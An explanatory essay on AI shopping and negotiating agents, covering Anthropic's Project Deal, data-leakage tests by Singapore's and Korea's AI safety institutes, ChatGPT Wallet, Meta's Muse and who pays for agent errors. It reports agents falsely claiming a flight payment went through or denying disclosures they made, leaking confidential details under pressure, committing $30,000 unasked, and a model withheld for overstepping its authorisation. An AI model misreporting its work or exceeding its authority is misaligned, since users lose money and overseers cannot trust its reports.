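Agents that imitate particular shoppers also tend to choose the same things. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), such agents closely matched their human counterparts on whether to buy anything, scoring 0.9 out of 1. But 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of people's. The researchers built these agents to test a shopping assistant, not to shop for anyone, but the result suggests that an agent can predict whether Ana will buy something more reliably than it can predict what she will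 pick.

### Real goods and real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people trading real goods, whereas most of these experiments used invented shoppers and sellers, so the results affected no one. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, recruited 69 of its employees who had things to sell. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, negotiated and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

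The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants rated the deals as fair, at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). They were broadly satisfied with how the agents had represented them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

One man's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste perfectly but met none of his needs. An approval step would have prevented the purchase, and Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should run without one in the real world.

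Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. Until the end, participants didn't know which version was real or how the four differed. In two of the extra versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People completed about two more deals on average with Opus. When both models sold the same item, one in each version, Opus got $3.64 more on average, which is a lot given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

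The participants didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be pleased because she never finds out that it could have sold for $65. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people's scrutiny will keep agents loyal to them.

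The experiment provides little evidence of how the agents compare with people, because nobody haggled over the same goods without an agent. The participants also worked for the company whose product they were rating, and they were trading inexpensive things with colleagues. A business that depended on such deals would presumably bargain harder.

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same market. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than the people's, even though everyone had similar agents. Who had written an agent's instructions mattered at least as much as the information or code that the agents shared. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people differed widely in "machine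 fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want, and this could be a new source of inequality.

In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions hardly mattered. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't sell more, and they neither got higher prices nor paid less once Anthropic allowed for the prices they had asked for at the start. The two results may be compatible. Anthropic compared hard and friendly bargaining styles, and Claude wrote everyone's instructions after interviewing them. Imas and colleagues had participants write their own, so a badly written instruction could do more harm. If that explains the difference, a short interview by the agent could protect users who aren't good at giving instructions.

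In both experiments, agents handled the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that research on agents that bargain for people tends to leave out how much control the user keeps. An agent could also give advice and let its user make the offers. Ana might do best with an agent that tells her what three similar bicycles sold for and lets her make the offer.

### Where an agent could do better than its user

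People have weaknesses that agents may not share, such as misreporting their preferences when honesty would serve them better. Some school systems assign places with a method called *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant ranks the schools and first applies to their favourite. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Those applicants then apply to the next school on their lists, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. Since every acceptance is provisional until the end, an applicant loses nothing by putting their true favourite first. People often put a safer choice first anyway, because they don't see this or don't trust the system.

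Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that agents gave their true rankings substantially more often than human participants had in comparable experiments. A parent who let an agent fill in the form might therefore get a better school place, provided the agent knew which school the parent liked best. But the agents weren't always more truthful under another method where honesty is also the best strategy than under one where lying can sometimes help, so strategy alone doesn't explain their honesty.

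Hoshino and colleagues also compared these systems with markets where the agents negotiated freely. The systems with fixed rules generally produced more efficient matches, and more stable ones, meaning that fewer participants could have done better by agreeing to swap partners. That fits the results from Microsoft's marketplace. An agent that bargains badly could still serve its user well in a shop with fixed prices, or anywhere else that it only has to state what the user wants and the rules determine the outcome.

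Agents may also be more consistent than people. Reusens and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and others in which ChatGPT's decisions about how to spend a budget were more consistent than people's. But consistency helps only if the agent has the right goal, and the student's agent had the wrong one when it consistently took the cheaper room.

A machine's judgement is easiest to justify using when the person can't be asked. Relatives correctly predict an unconscious patient's treatment wishes only about two thirds of the time, so an algorithm wouldn't have to be very accurate to improve on them. But overall accuracy would be a poor test of such an algorithm. In the stroke scenario, guessing "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate than the relatives were, but wrong about all five patients who didn't want the drug. A fair trial would therefore report accuracy separately for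 patients with unusual wishes.

### What agents disclose along the way

An agent acting for someone has to share information about that person with others, and sharing too much can make an otherwise good decision a bad one. If Ana's agent mentions that she would pay up to €200 for the bicycle, the owner has no reason to accept less.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks where nobody was trying to steal it (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, June 2026). Most of the tasks came from workplaces. In one, an assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, whose notes recorded that the assistant's own side was considering suing. In the most personal task, the agent booked a flight with the user's passport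 and card numbers, then added the flight to a calendar that other people could see.

Each institute ran the same three unnamed models ten times on each task, in its own test environment. Another model checked every run against a list of specific questions, such as whether an email contained a password. Agents passed 80% to 100% of the individual safety checks, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs went entirely right, with the task done correctly and no information mishandled. This range is lower because a run with even one failed check doesn't count as entirely right.

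Agents could complete a task well and still reveal information they should have withheld. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded details of the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every requirement for handling the enquiry but broke at least one rule about what they could reveal in every run. The third model broke none of these rules. The agents generally protected obvious secrets, such as passwords, but had more trouble when someone pressed them or when the right answer depended on who would read the message.

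The results also varied between the institutes. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model got everything right in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of Korea's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the marking criteria. So a figure from a single test of this kind is at best a rough guide. The same model also played the user and marked the runs, although people reviewed a tenth of them.

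Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. In one refund case, an agent told a customer that the company had flagged her as a critical risk, then reported that it had not disclosed the flags. In one of the flight bookings, the agent clicked "Pay" and said the payment had gone through, although the browser still showed the payment page. It then added both flights to the calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete. Waiting for the airline's own confirmation is safer than relying on the agent's message.

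## How much do people now hand over to agents, and what goes wrong?

Many of the agents in these experiments chose, bargained and paid without consulting anyone. The agents that companies offer the public have less freedom, at least where money is involved. As of December 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots can handle nearly all of a purchase, but they need the user's approval before they pay.

### Where the products stop

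Muse can research, fill out forms and negotiate without asking, but it needs approval before what Meta calls "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users also set some limits in advance, such as letting Muse read their email but not send any. A second agent on the same virtual machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. Users can read a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

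Dots use ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out that agents in the first release need approval for each purchase.

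Google's "Buy for Me" seems to work differently. According to Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, the user chooses an item and sets conditions for its price and brand, and Google buys it as soon as it meets them, with no further checkout. Chen cites no Google document for this, so it is less certain than the rules for Muse and Wallet. Amazon's assistant Rufus can also complete a purchase when the price reaches a set level, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*

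In a price-triggered purchase, the software has little to infer because the user has already decided what to buy and what to pay. The main risk is that the user's needs change before the purchase goes through. Ben might set an $80 limit for a pair of running shoes in March, buy a different pair in April, and still receive the original pair in May after its price drops.

### One purchase, from request to payment

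Suppose Ben lives in the United States, has saved a card in ChatGPT Wallet and asks his dot for "a desk lamp for under $60". Going by The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* and Myle, in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments*, the purchase would run as follows:

1. The dot searches for lamps, using the conversation and what it remembers about Ben, and puts one in a shop's basket.
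2. It shows Ben the lamp, the total price and the card it will charge.
3. Ben approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what he authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the token through its ordinary checkout, so neither the shop nor the dot receives Ben's real card details.

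The dot also passes Ben's address and contact details to the shop automatically, according to Financial Express. Muse has a similar arrangement with Link, a payment service from Stripe that creates a single-use card number.

Ben's lamp order may still fail. Some websites block agents by accident, and a shop's fraud checks may reject a legitimate order because an agent placed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* therefore advises customers to look for the retailer's own confirmation. Doing so would also have revealed the error in the Singapore and Korea tests, where an agent reported an unpaid flight as booked.

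By the time Ben sees the approval screen, the dot has already made most of the decision. He can reject the lamp, but he can't tell from the screen whether the shop had a better one further down the page.

### From single approvals to standing permission

Companies are gradually asking users for approval less often. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025, ChatGPT users had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase. ChatGPT Wallet asks once per purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, product category or time period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

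| | Who picks the product | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Usually the agent | Each purchase |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Usually the agent | Each purchase, with a security check |
| Google's Buy for Me, as Chen describes it | The user | The item and conditions, in advance |
| OpenAI's planned limits | The agent, within the limits | The limits, in advance |

The planned limits would go further than Google's feature. Ben would no longer choose the lamp himself or see it before paying, so the agent's judgement would matter much more than it does today.

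On 2 December, OpenAI wrote that its dots AI agents are now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still check before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). The change affects more than shopping. OpenAI also began offering dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan that day, so many more people will rely on the agents to judge when to ask permission.

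Fewer repeated questions would be welcome. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to ask before starting a task, more than half of its requests for information were unnecessary. But the agent has to infer how far an earlier permission extends. If Ana let her dot email her slides to one colleague, she may not want it to send them to another who asks. The agent also has to judge which actions are important. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when a mistake would be irreversible as when it would be contained. OpenAI may have trained dots to do better than those agents, but the passage that PYMNTS quotes contains no measurements.

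### Ten million users and very few deliveries

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's Muse agent had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within weeks of its launch, and that about 25% of them used it each day. Shopping was the most common use, followed by personal productivity and connecting to services such as email and calendars (Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*). The research firm Sensor Tower counted 10.9 million downloads (The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*). That makes Meta's figure plausible, though downloading the agent doesn't mean someone gave it a task.

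Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb see hardly any of this activity. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). DoorDash's chief executive said agents had placed "maybe several hundred" orders since the option became available. DoorDash averaged three million deliveries a day in 2025 (etailment, 2026, *DoorDash*). Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day and described the number from agents as "very non-material".

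The two sets of figures measure different things. Someone who asks Muse to compare headphones counts as shopping with it, even if they then buy the headphones themselves. According to data from the security company HUMAN, Muse accounts for 72% of daily requests that AI agents make to websites, and 84% of these requests go to product and search pages (Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*). This fits the idea that people mostly use agents to look for things but doesn't prove it, because an agent that buys something also has to open many product pages first.

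Zuckerberg also said that more than a quarter of users averaged purchases of over $200. Taken literally, this would mean at least $500 million of purchases. He may have meant a quarter of only the users who bought something, in which case the total could be far smaller. It also isn't clear whether Muse paid for these purchases or only helped find them.

Uber and DoorDash may have missed some agents' orders. Muse can use passwords that its users share with it, so an order it places could look as if the customer placed it. But even if Uber recognised only one agent order in ten, agents would account for only about one in 63,000 orders. All three companies are also building AI tools, which gives them a reason to play down their rivals' agents, but it isn't obviously a reason to misstate a count to investors.

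An agent saves people very little time on ordering a taxi or a takeaway. Uber's chief executive says ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds and ordering from Uber Eats takes 90. At $30 an hour, those 50 seconds are worth 42 cents, less than the 50 cents that a one-minute question costs in the earlier examples. If Ben has to describe the trip to an agent and then approve it, he will probably spend longer than he would in the app. Agents should be more useful for tedious jobs, such as getting a phone bill reduced, but these companies' figures don't include such jobs.

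Planning a trip takes longer, but many people don't want to hand it over. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told analysts that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that they want to look at photographs and decide with their companions. He has an interest in saying so, since Airbnb plans to introduce its own agent early next year. Still, Turkle raised the same objection to delegating things other people enjoy.

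In other cases, people who want to use an agent can't. Amazon blocked Muse soon after it launched, citing privacy and security, while Walmart welcomes agents. Mousicos reports that users also had trouble on the sites of eBay, Delta and Pizza Hut. These blocks can also make an agent's choices worse. If Ben asks for the cheapest lamp and his agent can't open Amazon, it can only find the cheapest lamp sold elsewhere, and he may not realise that it left Amazon out.

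These numbers could rise quickly, because at the time of the counts Dots were available only on more expensive plans and Wallet didn't exist yet. PYMNTS cites a survey in which 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. But people are often wrong about what they will do, and "shop with" could again mean search. The orders measured so far suggest that millions of people let an agent look for things, but far fewer let it buy them.

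### A speaking slot for $30,000

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology company, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford (CBS News, citing the New York Times).

The agent carried out the task as worded, so the execution wasn't at fault. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. Lee had a reason to blame the instructions, since the product was his, and the article doesn't say which instructions conflicted. If Heyneman never mentioned money, the agent failed at inference. People seldom say that they don't want to spend $30,000, just as Ana didn't mention her university's limit, and an agent that noticed the fee should have known it was a reason to stop. If asking a question costs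 50 cents, the act-or-ask rule would let the agent go ahead without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 60,000 such decisions.

Lee said that agents can do ordinary shopping but are "fundamentally hard to trust". He said that he likes to control where his own money goes, and that his company doesn't recommend agents for shopping.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The agent stayed within its budget, but it seems to have lacked, or not used, that information. It therefore failed to infer what he needed, though a fuller interview beforehand might have prevented this.

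An agent can also understand a request and still do more than the user allowed. The day before OpenAI launched dots, one of its safety executives explained that the company wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within ...", CBS News reported. Scope presumably means what the task includes, and authorisation means what the model may do to complete it. If Ben asks an agent to find out the cost of cancelling his gym membership, cancelling it would be outside the scope, even if he has been complaining about the gym for months.

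OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether the model misjudged its limits or recognised them and carried on. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. Altman called the model "a little bit worse" on a few of the company's tests. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the decision isn't evidence that they have the same fault. But it does show that a newer model can be worse at staying within its authority, which is another reason not to assume that this ability improves with general progress.

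We can't tell from these few cases how often agents go wrong, because newspapers report costly mistakes like the $30,000 fee and not small ones like the wrong brand of yoghurt. If one in twenty of the 500 Uber Eats orders had contained a mistake, 25 orders would have been wrong that week and the public would probably never have heard about it. Myle mentions wrong quantities, unintended substitutions and product variants the user never chose as likely problems with Wallet. Some people, like the seller of the broken bicycle in Project Deal, will never find out that their agent did badly.

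### Do people check what they approve?

An approval step can catch a mistake only if the user can see it on the screen and looks for it. Heyneman would surely have noticed a $30,000 fee, and the snowboarder would have recognised his own board. A wrong size or a non-refundable fare is easier to miss. Ben could not have learned from the screen that the seller would have accepted less, however carefully he checked.

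A face scan confirms that Ben approved the purchase, which protects him against someone else using his account, but he may have approved it without reading the details. There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read what shopping agents show them. The closest is the user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where even a better display barely helped people spot wrong results. Those participants knew that checking was their task, so someone approving a lamp purchase while waiting for a bus will probably be less careful.

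Experience could make this worse, even for people who aren't lazy. Suppose that reading an approval screen properly takes Ben a minute, worth 50 cents, and that a wrong grocery item costs $5. If the agent is wrong one time in ten, reading saves him 50 cents on average, just enough to justify the minute. If the agent improves until it is wrong one time in fifty, reading saves only 10 cents, and he is right to stop. But if the agent is wrong equally often about flights, approving a $400 non-refundable flight without reading costs him $8 on average. He is likely to carry the habit over, because he approves groceries and flights with the same gesture.

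A run of good purchases is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. An agent that is wrong one time in ten still has a 4% chance of getting thirty in a row right. And if those thirty purchases were groceries, they are little evidence that the agent will choose flights well.

It is uncertain whether people relax in this way with personal agents. Some may become more careful after a bad purchase, or keep reading the proposals because they enjoy it. The companies could help answer this by publishing how often users reject proposed purchases, and how often they return ones they approved, in their first week and in their tenth. A falling rejection rate could mean better proposals or less reading. If returns rose at the same time, less reading would be the more likely explanation.

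Companies may not want to slow their customers down. Asianet Newsable reports that Meta plans to charge businesses fees on purchases that Muse arranges, so Meta would earn more if users approved more purchases. An approval screen that served the user would be brief for a box of teabags but hard to skip for a flight, where it could ask Ben to pick his travel date again before paying.

Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. If Ben lets his dot spend up to $50 a week on groceries, its mistakes can cost him no more than $50 a week. A limit would have prevented the Davos fee, but not the snowboard, which was within budget. An expiry date would stop the dot from buying the running shoes that Ben no longer wants. So for small routine purchases, OpenAI's planned controls on spending, categories and time could be safer than asking people to approve each one, provided people set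 low limits and don't raise them whenever the agent reaches one.

### Who pays for a mistake?

If Ben's lamp arrives broken, he has much the same protection as any other customer. OpenAI says Wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", and The Paypers gives defective items as an example. The shop remains responsible for returns. Muse's purchases through Link come with free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and no-fee returns, and eligible ones also have a return guarantee.

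It is less clear what happens when the shop has done everything correctly and the agent chose the wrong thing. According to Fortune (2026), Visa says it will apply essentially the same rules as for any other payment, checking whether the customer really intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. Visa acknowledges that even when both are true, something that "happened in the middle" could still have caused a problem. It is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to help find out what happened in such cases, but these changes don't settle who pays.

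Wallet's record could help either the buyer or the shop. If Ben approved a black lamp and the shop sent a white one, the record supports him. But if the dot put the white lamp in the basket and he approved it without looking, the record suggests that he intended to buy it. Myle notes that the launch materials don't fully explain how refunds, returns or agent errors would be handled.

American Express goes further, promising to protect eligible customers "from charges related to AI agent error" on purchases through specified agents, according to CBS News. That could cover the white lamp if Ben had asked for a black one. It would be harder to apply if he had asked for "something that suits the room", because the agent's choice could be checked only against his later opinion. Such protection therefore probably works best for stated wishes, but agents did worst on unstated ones in the tests of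 intent inference.

Ben can send most goods back, though this takes some time even when the return is free. If he approves a non-refundable hotel room or flight by mistake, he will probably have to pay for it himself unless his card covers agent errors or the seller makes an exception.
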